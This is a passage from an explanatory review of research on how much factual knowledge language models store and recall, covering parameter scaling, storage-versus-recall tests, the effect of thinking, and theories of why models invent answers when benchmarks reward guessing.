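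Models can get facts wrong even about famous subjects. For entities with Wikipedia articles in 16 or more languages, the models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding or opening years. For entities with articles in one to five languages, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that nearly every page about a famous bridge repeats its name, while few give the year it opened. The famous group contains only 39 questions, so its figures are rough, but they fit the earlier example of Dante's guild.

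Li's original aim was to work out the size of closed models by reading the line backwards, from accuracy to parameters. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan reran the code and found two serious problems:

- The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, and the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This favoured small models, which guess more, and so flattened the line. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model.
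- They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. Many of these names belonged to more than one researcher.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Li replied with estimates between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion, depending on the scoring choices, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

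Closed models' scores therefore show how much the models know, but not how much of that knowledge is due to size. The scores are still some evidence against the BLOOM forecast. Even the top of Li's range for GPT-5.5 is less than 1/60,000 of a quintillion parameters, yet the model answers two thirds of the questions in a tier made up of ones that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 got wrong.

### Refusals and thinking

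The revised scoring gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so a cautious model can appear to know less than it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, the older model abstained on 15% of the questions and the newer one on 85%. Scores for Claude Opus also fell from version 4.6 (73.5%) to 4.7 (67.6%) and 4.8 (61.9%) as abstentions became more common. Li thinks caution explains most of the difference between the two Sonnet models. That is plausible, but the scores can't show how many of the unanswered questions the newer model could have answered.

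Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried to remove this problem by changing the prompt. Its page *SimpleQA Verified* describes how it runs a test of 1,000 short factual questions. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding a note that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it tested again, the average share of unanswered questions fell from 15% to under 1%. These scores are better for comparing what models know, though they also include more lucky guesses.

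Many models can also generate text before their final answer, which developers call *thinking*. Li compared 30 models with and without it. Thinking raised the overall score in 18 cases and by 2.3 points on average, about the same gain as the fitted line gives for a model 1.4 times larger. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the comparison. On tier 6, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 46.4%.

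On average, thinking helped most on tiers 3 and 4 and made no difference on tier 7. Li concludes that it helps models retrieve facts they have stored but can't supply missing ones. Some of the losses may again be due to caution, since several models abstained more often when they used thinking.

### Whether newer models store more per parameter

Small models have improved quickly on many tests. The *Densing Law*, proposed in 2024, holds that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this applied to facts, a small model would soon know as much as today's largest ones.

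To test this, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months,

where N is the number of parameters and β₂ is the monthly gain for models of the same size. A tenfold increase in size was worth 14.9 points in this set. A doubling every 3.5 months should therefore add 14.9 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 points a month, or about 15 a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33 and a p-value of 0.19, so Li found no clear improvement over time.

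The result rules out the pace of the Densing Law but not slower progress. Knowledge per parameter would double about every 14 months at the upper end of the interval, and nearly every three years at the central estimate.

If newer models abstain more often, they will score lower under Li's revised rule, which could hide some progress. But the first version of the paper, which penalised wrong answers and so favoured cautious models, found a monthly change of −0.10 points, also indistinguishable from zero. Sturgeon and Chan repeated that analysis adjusting for developer and model family, without the thinking versions, and without the open reference models. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero every time. More frequent abstention is therefore unlikely to explain the flat trend.

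Among models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose by 0.6. SimpleQA scores rose by only 0.03 points a month, but this figure is uncertain because it is based on just ten models.

Li explains the contrast by dividing a model's parameters between facts, language and general skills. Better training can let a model store a skill such as arithmetic in fewer parameters, because one procedure solves many problems. A founding year can't be derived from anything else the model has stored, so it always takes a certain number of bits to store.

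This argument implies a limit on how many facts a model can hold, but it doesn't explain why models have made so little progress. Models probably store far fewer facts than they have room for, so better training could increase their factual knowledge without compressing facts further. Allen-Zhu and Li achieved this by marking the useful text in the training data. The flat trend may mean that developers of open models have focused on reasoning and coding instead.

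Li presents his result as a refutation of the Densing Law. Sturgeon and Chan consider that too strong, because the law was not meant to cover factual recall. Both sides accept the narrower finding that recent open models recall rare facts little better, if at all, than older ones of the same size.

### Scores on SimpleQA

Companies rarely publish results on Li's questions, but many report SimpleQA scores. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects published scores, lists several OpenAI models with browsing turned off. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two. OpenAI has not disclosed the models' sizes, but it markets the "mini" and "nano" models as smaller versions.

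| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini, thinking | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano, thinking | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

The comparison between o3 and o4-mini is the most informative. Both models answered almost every question, so abstention can't explain why o4-mini, the smaller model, got fewer than half as many right as o3. For the GPT-5 models, the difference in accuracy partly reflects how often the smaller ones abstained.

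SimpleQA Verified is Google's cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from the original SimpleQA set, with near-duplicates removed and more answers checked. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that accuracy had risen from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a large gain for one generation, but without the two models' sizes, nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from more parameters.

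Scores on this test are not always comparable. Google's official leaderboard uses the harmonic mean of two figures, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of those it attempts that it gets right. A model that answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and abstains on another 40 gets 40% on the first and 67% on the second, for a score of 50%. Epoch AI would report 40% for the same model. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the test questions in training.

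Newer models have been tested on AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test by Jackson and colleagues. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The best score was 4.8 when the test came out in 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. Models can also raise their score by abstaining when they don't know an answer, so this rise may be only partly due to knowing more facts. Accuracy has improved too, from a best of 39% in the original paper to 55.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in later figures from Artificial Analysis. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

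### What a tenfold increase buys

Among open models, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 points on Li's mix of questions, so doubling a model's size adds a little under 5. The gain can be larger within a single tier. At the average rate for tier 4, going from 20% to 80% would take about a hundredfold increase in parameters. That would be expensive, but the increase is far smaller than the BLOOM forecast would suggest.

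A gain of 16 points can still represent a great many facts, since a model with ten times the parameters could store about ten times as many. In the earlier illustration with a million entities, a model with facts about the 100,000 most-mentioned ones would score only 16 points higher on questions drawn in proportion to mentions than a model with facts about only the top 10,000. The match with Li's figure is a coincidence, since he used equal numbers of questions from each tier. In both cases, though, accuracy rises slowly because each further step into the long tail contains many more facts than the one before. Even the larger model in the illustration would have no facts about the remaining 900,000 entities.

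## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

When a model gives the wrong birthplace for a minor composer, the right one may still be stored in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that this is usually the case when the strongest models get a fact wrong, at least for facts from Wikipedia. They distinguish *encoding*, which is storing a fact in the parameters, from *recall*, which is producing it when asked. In their tests, leading models had encoded nearly all the facts but often failed to recall them, especially the rare ones.

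### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model that can't name the band may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to recall the band when given the club. An accuracy score counts both as the same error.

To tell them apart, Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the facts and wrote the questions. The researchers dropped a fact if a web search suggested that any of its questions was unclear or had several answers. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. Its questions are typical:

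- Two questions test encoding. One gives the article's text up to the answer, including the names of three other founders, and breaks off at "along with bassist". The other gives the same passage but ends by asking for the bassist's name.
- Four questions test knowledge, with no passage. Two of them ask for the bassist, in different wordings. The other two are reversed and ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.
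- The last four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

Each model answered every question eight times. If c answers are right and i are wrong, the grade is

g = c / (c + i).

A model *encodes* a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage questions. It *knows* the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. The researchers turned thinking off for the encoding test because a model could use thinking to work out an answer it had not stored. They tested knowledge with and without thinking.

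The combinations give five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
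| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had stored but could not recall about a quarter of all facts, and GPT-5 about a third. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 12% for GPT-5.

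In the Gemma 3 family, size improved both storage and recall. Of the facts each model had encoded, the smallest model recalled 6% without thinking and the largest 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more but do not necessarily recall better, because recall failures rose from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But the smallest model had encoded too few facts to have many recall failures.

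### Popular and rare facts

The researchers then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Most-viewed fifth | Least-viewed fifth | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

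Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model both stored and recalled directly, which is 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If the model had stored rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%. By this measure, failure to store facts explains about 3 points of the 24-point gap, and poor recall explains the rest.

The gap in recall was much larger than the gap in encoding for ten of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, for which failure to store facts matters much more. The older view that models fail to learn rare facts may therefore have been right about the 2022 models it was based on.

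A rare fact may be harder to recall because the model has seen it in only one setting. The model may then depend on the sentences that preceded the fact, like the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on a single version of each biography. The encoding test supplies those sentences, but a short question does not. The wording of the question seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to Wikipedia's with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference.

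Recall also depends heavily on the subject's name. *ShadowBench* (2026) compared ordinary questions with versions that hide the name. A Qwen model's accuracy on one group of well-known technology subjects fell from 74% to 62%. The leading models lost the most accuracy on niche subjects, even though they could answer many questions about them when given the name (78% in one group). Part of the loss must come from having to identify the subject first.

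### Reversed questions

Models often fail to answer a question that reverses the order in which the training text gave the fact, a problem researchers call the *reversal curse*. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions about facts it had encoded, but only 74% of the reversed ones. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both.

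Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models have stored the link in both directions but can't produce the answer in one of them. A simpler explanation is that the options help. A multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk lists Oasis among the options, so a model can check whether each band played its first gig there, which requires only the link from the band to the club. Lu and colleagues also found that learning a fact in both directions takes as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts, which suggests that models store each direction separately. The multiple-choice results do show that the model has stored something useful about the fact, which it can't use when the question comes without options.

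### Whether the test exaggerates the problem

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each question, with or without a passage, and the outcomes are independent. It would be scored as encoding 96% of facts (1 − 0.2²) but knowing only 41% (0.8⁴), even though the passage makes no difference.

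Real outcomes are not independent, since a model that can answer one wording can usually answer the other. But the rule still has a large effect. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when only the two direct questions counted, but 65% when it had to pass all four. About half of its apparent recall failures on encoded facts therefore come from the reversed questions. Someone who asks only where Oasis first played is less likely to encounter a recall failure than the headline figures suggest.

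The rule also distorts the comparison between popular and rare facts. The table shows the pass rates on single questions that would produce Gemini 3 Pro's results if all outcomes were independent.

| | Most-viewed fifth | Least-viewed fifth | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage question | 93% | 77% | 16 |
| One knowledge question about an encoded fact | 96% | 89% | 7 |

Under this extreme assumption, popularity would affect storage more than recall, the opposite of the published conclusion. The true values must lie between those in the two tables. The two passage questions share a passage and an answer, so their outcomes are probably closely linked and the real distortion is probably much smaller than this. Still, separate results for each question would allow a better comparison of the two gaps.

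Another objection is that the passage may let a model guess the answer. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess, and little in the passage about Love and Money points to the name Bobby Paterson. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely guess the answer from the passage. A strong model could still combine a clue in the passage with a fact it has only partly stored. For example, it might give the right city a probability of 20% when asked directly, or odds of 1 to 4. If the passage multiplies these odds by eight, they become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The fact then counts as encoded but not recalled, even though the model had only partly learned it.

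Half-learned facts probably don't explain most of the result. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when the required grade was 0.99 instead of 0.5. A strong model with a good clue could occasionally reach that grade, but it could hardly do so for almost every fact.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a much smaller hint, only the first token of the right answer. It compares the effect of this hint with that of wrong first tokens that are equally plausible and belong to the same type of answer, which makes it easier to separate recall from guessing. The paper also cites evidence for stored but inaccessible facts that does not depend on a passage. In a 2025 experiment, models ranked a correct answer first among the candidates but failed to produce it even after a great many attempts.

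### Wikipedia is not the deep tail

WikiProfile covers only a small part of what people might ask about. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and other websites often copy its articles, particularly the opening paragraphs. Even the least-viewed fifth of the pages are about subjects that have a Wikipedia article with an opening of at least 50 words. That group could include Conti but probably not a village church organist. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sources.

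In the most obscure tier of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, even the best models answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly. They could still have stored more of these facts than they recalled. If they recalled them as well as Gemini 3 Pro with thinking recalls rare Wikipedia facts (83%), they would have stored about 30% of them. If recall were only half as good, they would have stored about 60%.

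The effect of thinking is better evidence of whether the models stored these facts. Thinking recovers many stored Wikipedia facts that models can't recall directly, but it made no difference on average in that tier. The most likely explanation is that the models never stored most of the answers, although greater caution in thinking mode may have hidden some facts they recovered. For leading models, then, recall is the main obstacle to answering questions about encyclopedia facts, while storage is probably the main obstacle for rarer facts.

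### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because they leave out facts that a model could recall directly but got wrong when thinking.

More varied answers are unlikely to explain the gain. A model that tries more possibilities will sometimes hit the right answer, but it should also become less consistent, and these models gave the same right answer more reliably when thinking. The Gemma models had no special training for thinking, and the larger ones did become less consistent when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. The models are also unlikely to have worked out the answers from other facts, because each question requires only one fact.

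Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. They replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length matters. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers. On SimpleQA Verified, however, filler beyond about 2,000 tokens reduced the benefit.

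Filler never fully matched real thinking over repeated attempts, so the content must also help. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest before the question with thinking turned off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. When asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal, it named the wrong man, but it correctly named Birendra after reading its own list of the first nine. The researchers call this *factual priming*, because related facts make the answer easier to retrieve. The Nepal example is not ideal, since listing kings in order is also a way to work out which one was tenth.

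Further training can improve recall too. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open 20-billion-parameter model, by rewarding it for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. It rose only from 3.5% to 4.1% on the more obscure SimpleQA, which could be chance. The small gain makes sense if a model of this size has stored few of those facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that reward-based training works only if the model already produces the right answer sometimes. The training makes that answer more likely but adds no new facts.

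Training can also damage recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on a specialist field, its accuracy on TriviaQA questions fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The paper interprets this as the model losing access to facts rather than losing the facts themselves. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the multiple-choice tests asked different questions. TriviaQA scoring also required an exact match with an accepted answer, so a change in how the model phrases its answers could explain part of the drop.

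### When thinking leads to a wrong answer

Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with and without thinking. Thinking corrected 11.7% of all answers but made another 7.5% wrong, for a net gain of about 4 points. The other four models they tested, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Some of these changes may be random, because a model can give different answers on two runs in the same mode. But the thinking that preceded the newly wrong answers often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", and Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking led the model to confuse entities or add unsupported details.

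The facts that a model lists for itself may also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a web search. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right in 71% of cases when every fact in the thinking was correct, but in only 32% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA Verified, the figures were 41% and 26%. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. These slopes are weaker evidence than they appear, because some of the rates come from as few as ten attempts, and random error in the rate without false facts tends to flatten the line even if false facts do no harm.

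Choosing only attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But anyone who can check those facts on the web can look up the answer instead.

The danger is greatest when there is nothing to recall. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test with questions about subjects that do not exist, models trained to reason invented answers more often than other models. They did better when asked directly whether a subject existed, but worse on the other types of question. Longer thinking does not seem to be the cause, since GPT-OSS-20B invented answers less often at medium thinking effort than at low. Thinking also does not reliably lead a model to abstain. In the tests for *Jais 3*, the models that rarely abstained had thinking set to high effort.

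## Why the gap is filled with an invented answer

A model that has not stored a fact, or can't recall it, often gives a specific wrong answer instead of "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, but each looked like the name of something real.

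Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work or used to work at OpenAI, give two reasons why models invent answers. Pretraining teaches a model what an answer should look like even when it can't teach the answer itself. Later, developers compare models using tests that give no credit for declining to answer.

### A birthday missing from the training text

Suppose a pretrained model has to continue the sentence "Anton Reiter, the village organist, was born on", and its training text never mentions this (invented) man. But the text contains millions of other sentences in which a date follows "was born on", and the model has learned from them to write a month, then a day, then a year that suits the context.

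Leaving the year aside, a model with no information about Reiter spreads its probability over 365 dates, at about 0.27% each. It still has to write something, so it might pick "March", which has a probability of about 8.5%, and then "14", one of 31 days at about 3.2% each. The finished date has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The sentence reads just like one giving a famous composer's birthday, because nothing in it shows how low the date's probability was.

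"I don't know" would be a safer continuation, but it hardly ever follows "was born on" in ordinary text, because writers who don't know a birthday usually leave it out.

The form is much easier to learn than the date because every sentence about a birthday contains it. Zucchet's small model, for example, learned which cities are possible birthplaces long before it learned who was born where. Real guesses are less evenly spread than in this example because a name can suggest a country or a century. These hints make the guess right more often, and more believable when it is wrong.

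### Estimating what the text leaves out

Good–Turing estimation uses the training text to estimate how often a model will face such a gap. The method is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. These 200 facts are *singletons*. Now remove one statement at random. There is a 200 in 1,000 chance that the other 999 never mention its subject. The next statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of being about someone new:

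probability of an unseen person ≈ singletons / all statements = 200 / 1,000 = 20%.

This ratio is the *singleton rate*, which some papers call the monofact rate. It is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800 statements were about 50 celebrities, 80% of the people in the collection would be singletons, but the rate would still be 20%.

The model has read each of the 200 people's birthdays once, so with a perfect memory it would get them right. It has to guess about the people the collection has missed, and the number of people seen once only indicates how many of those there are.

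### From unseen facts to false statements

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) to derive a minimum rate of false statements for pretrained models. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model assigns probabilities that match how often statements occur in the source of its training text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration.

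If 20% of the source's birthday statements are about people missing from the training text, a calibrated model should give about 20% of its probability to such statements too. It can only guess the dates, so about 19.9% of its statements will be false (20% × 364/365). The general result is roughly

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration,

where miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the source. The full formula also subtracts two terms that are small when the training set is large and false statements are far more numerous than true ones.

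Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, list four assumptions behind the proof:

- Each document states one fact.
- The training text contains no false statements.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true.

The second assumption makes the result more striking, because it means a model would invent facts even if its training data contained no false ones. The fourth limits the result to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out the way it can work out that 2.3 is less than 8.7.

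In science, too, some untested statements are more plausible than others. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on data with more singletons, the models correctly predicted more chemical formulas and DNA changes from after their training data ended. Giving probability to unseen statements can therefore lead a model to discoveries as well as falsehoods. An unknown organist's birthday is different, because no date is more plausible than another.

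Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions, and to training text that contains abstentions. In their version, each question has one right answer, which is drawn at random from a fixed set and can be written in only one way. The minimum again equals the singleton rate, minus miscalibration and a margin for chance. For 1,000 statements the margin is over 100 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the birthday example, which only illustrates the idea. The margin falls to about 12 points for a million statements and 1.5 points for 100 million.

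Hallucination can still be avoided. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

### A test with films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were *bigram* models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 lines from a film database. Each line listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The model then generated 10,000 lines, and any false line counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about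 0% to about 50%.

The formula allows a rate of only 50% at the top because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. However, a bigram model is very different from a modern language model. The bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can attach the wrong year to a film no matter how often the right one appeared in its training data.

Miao and Kearns therefore also trained four small T5 and GPT-2 models, which use the same general type of network as today's chatbots. They used invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8% as training data. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again hallucinated less, and they learned faster. The relationship varied so much between models and data sets that the researchers did not try to give a single figure for it.

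They then repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training, to make the models overconfident about those examples. With a singleton rate of 28%, this cut the hallucination rate of T5-Small by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have improved it slightly. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

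Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote freely. After the repetition, a model gives more probability to facts it has learned well and less to doubtful ones, so the reduction does not mean that the models learned more rare facts. When a user asks about a particular obscure person, the model can't switch to a subject it has learned better.

### Grading that rewards guessing

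Training after pretraining can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L × (1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if

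p > L / (1 + L).

With a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and a 3-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten well-known tests and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some invented details might get 5 or 6.

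They also ran SimpleQA on two OpenAI models. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

When the prompt included an instruction to guess and a statement that only right answers counted, GPT-5 mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Out of every 100 questions, about 62 abstentions became roughly 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones, so most of the abstentions had been justified.

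Another experiment tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Right, with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
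| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question, so that models can guess when there is no penalty and abstain otherwise.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but not how much of the guessing in current models results from such scores. Developers can resist the incentive, and some apparently do. In Li's comparison, newer Claude models abstained more often than older ones even though this lowered their scores.

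### Where the right answer ranks

Later training can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models with their fully trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The table follows one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, through the later training stages of the Tülu 3 project.

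| Latest stage of training | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Pairs of better and worse responses | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Rewards for answers a program can check | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common while confident correct answers nearly quadrupled, so a confident answer was about three times as likely to be wrong after all the training as before it. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on example answers teaches a model to concentrate its probability on one response. Training on pairs then keeps widening the gap between the better and worse response, with no built-in limit.

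These counts are imprecise. Different tables in the paper give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same pretrained Llama model and the same number of questions. Different prompts may explain part of this variation. All the tables still show a steep rise in confident errors after later training.

When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question, 68% of the confident errors kept coming back as the same wrong answer. A safeguard that compares two answers can't catch an error the model repeats.

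The researchers took 500 confident errors from each of two fully trained models. For each error, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by its probability as the start of the answer, then checked where the first token of the right answer ranked. PopQA represents rare facts here, and TriviaQA represents common ones.

| Model and question set | Errors | Median rank of the right token | In the top 5 | In the top 100 |
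|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 320 | 42 | 21% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 180 | 6 | 46% | 92% |
| Qwen 8B, PopQA | 310 | 16 | 28% | 81% |
| Qwen 8B, TriviaQA | 190 | 5 | 56% | 94% |

The right answer was often among the leading candidates for common facts, but for rare facts it usually ranked behind a dozen or more wrong tokens, as one would expect if the model had little information beyond the type of answer required.

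These ranks come only from confident errors, so they do not apply to rare facts in general. The two question sets also differ in more than rarity. Even a rank of 42 is close to the top of Mistral's 32,768 tokens, but this does not necessarily mean the model has partly learned the fact, because many names start with the same token. A rank far down the list does not prove that the fact is missing either, since models often fail to recall stored facts when asked directly.

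### Errors that singletons do not explain

The singleton rate sets a minimum even for a model with perfect memory, but real models also fail to retain facts they have read. Suppose that 60 people appear exactly twice in the collection of 1,000 birthday statements. If we remove one of their 120 statements, its subject appears just once in the rest. By the same reasoning as before, about 12% of new statements will be about people the model has read about once. If the model retains nothing from a single exposure, it will have to guess in about 32% of cases instead of 20%.

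Errors about famous subjects need another explanation. Country capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But OLMo-7B got many well-documented facts wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro could not always recall facts it had stored about popular subjects. The training text contained these facts, so the models failed either to learn them or to recall them. A model can also repeat a common error from its training text. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the text has no errors.

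Kalai and colleagues attribute some other errors to models that are badly suited to a task. They show that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose a model has to judge a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. The share of false statements it writes will be at least about twice the share it misjudges in this test. This minimum again assumes that the model is well calibrated and that there are far more possible errors than valid answers.

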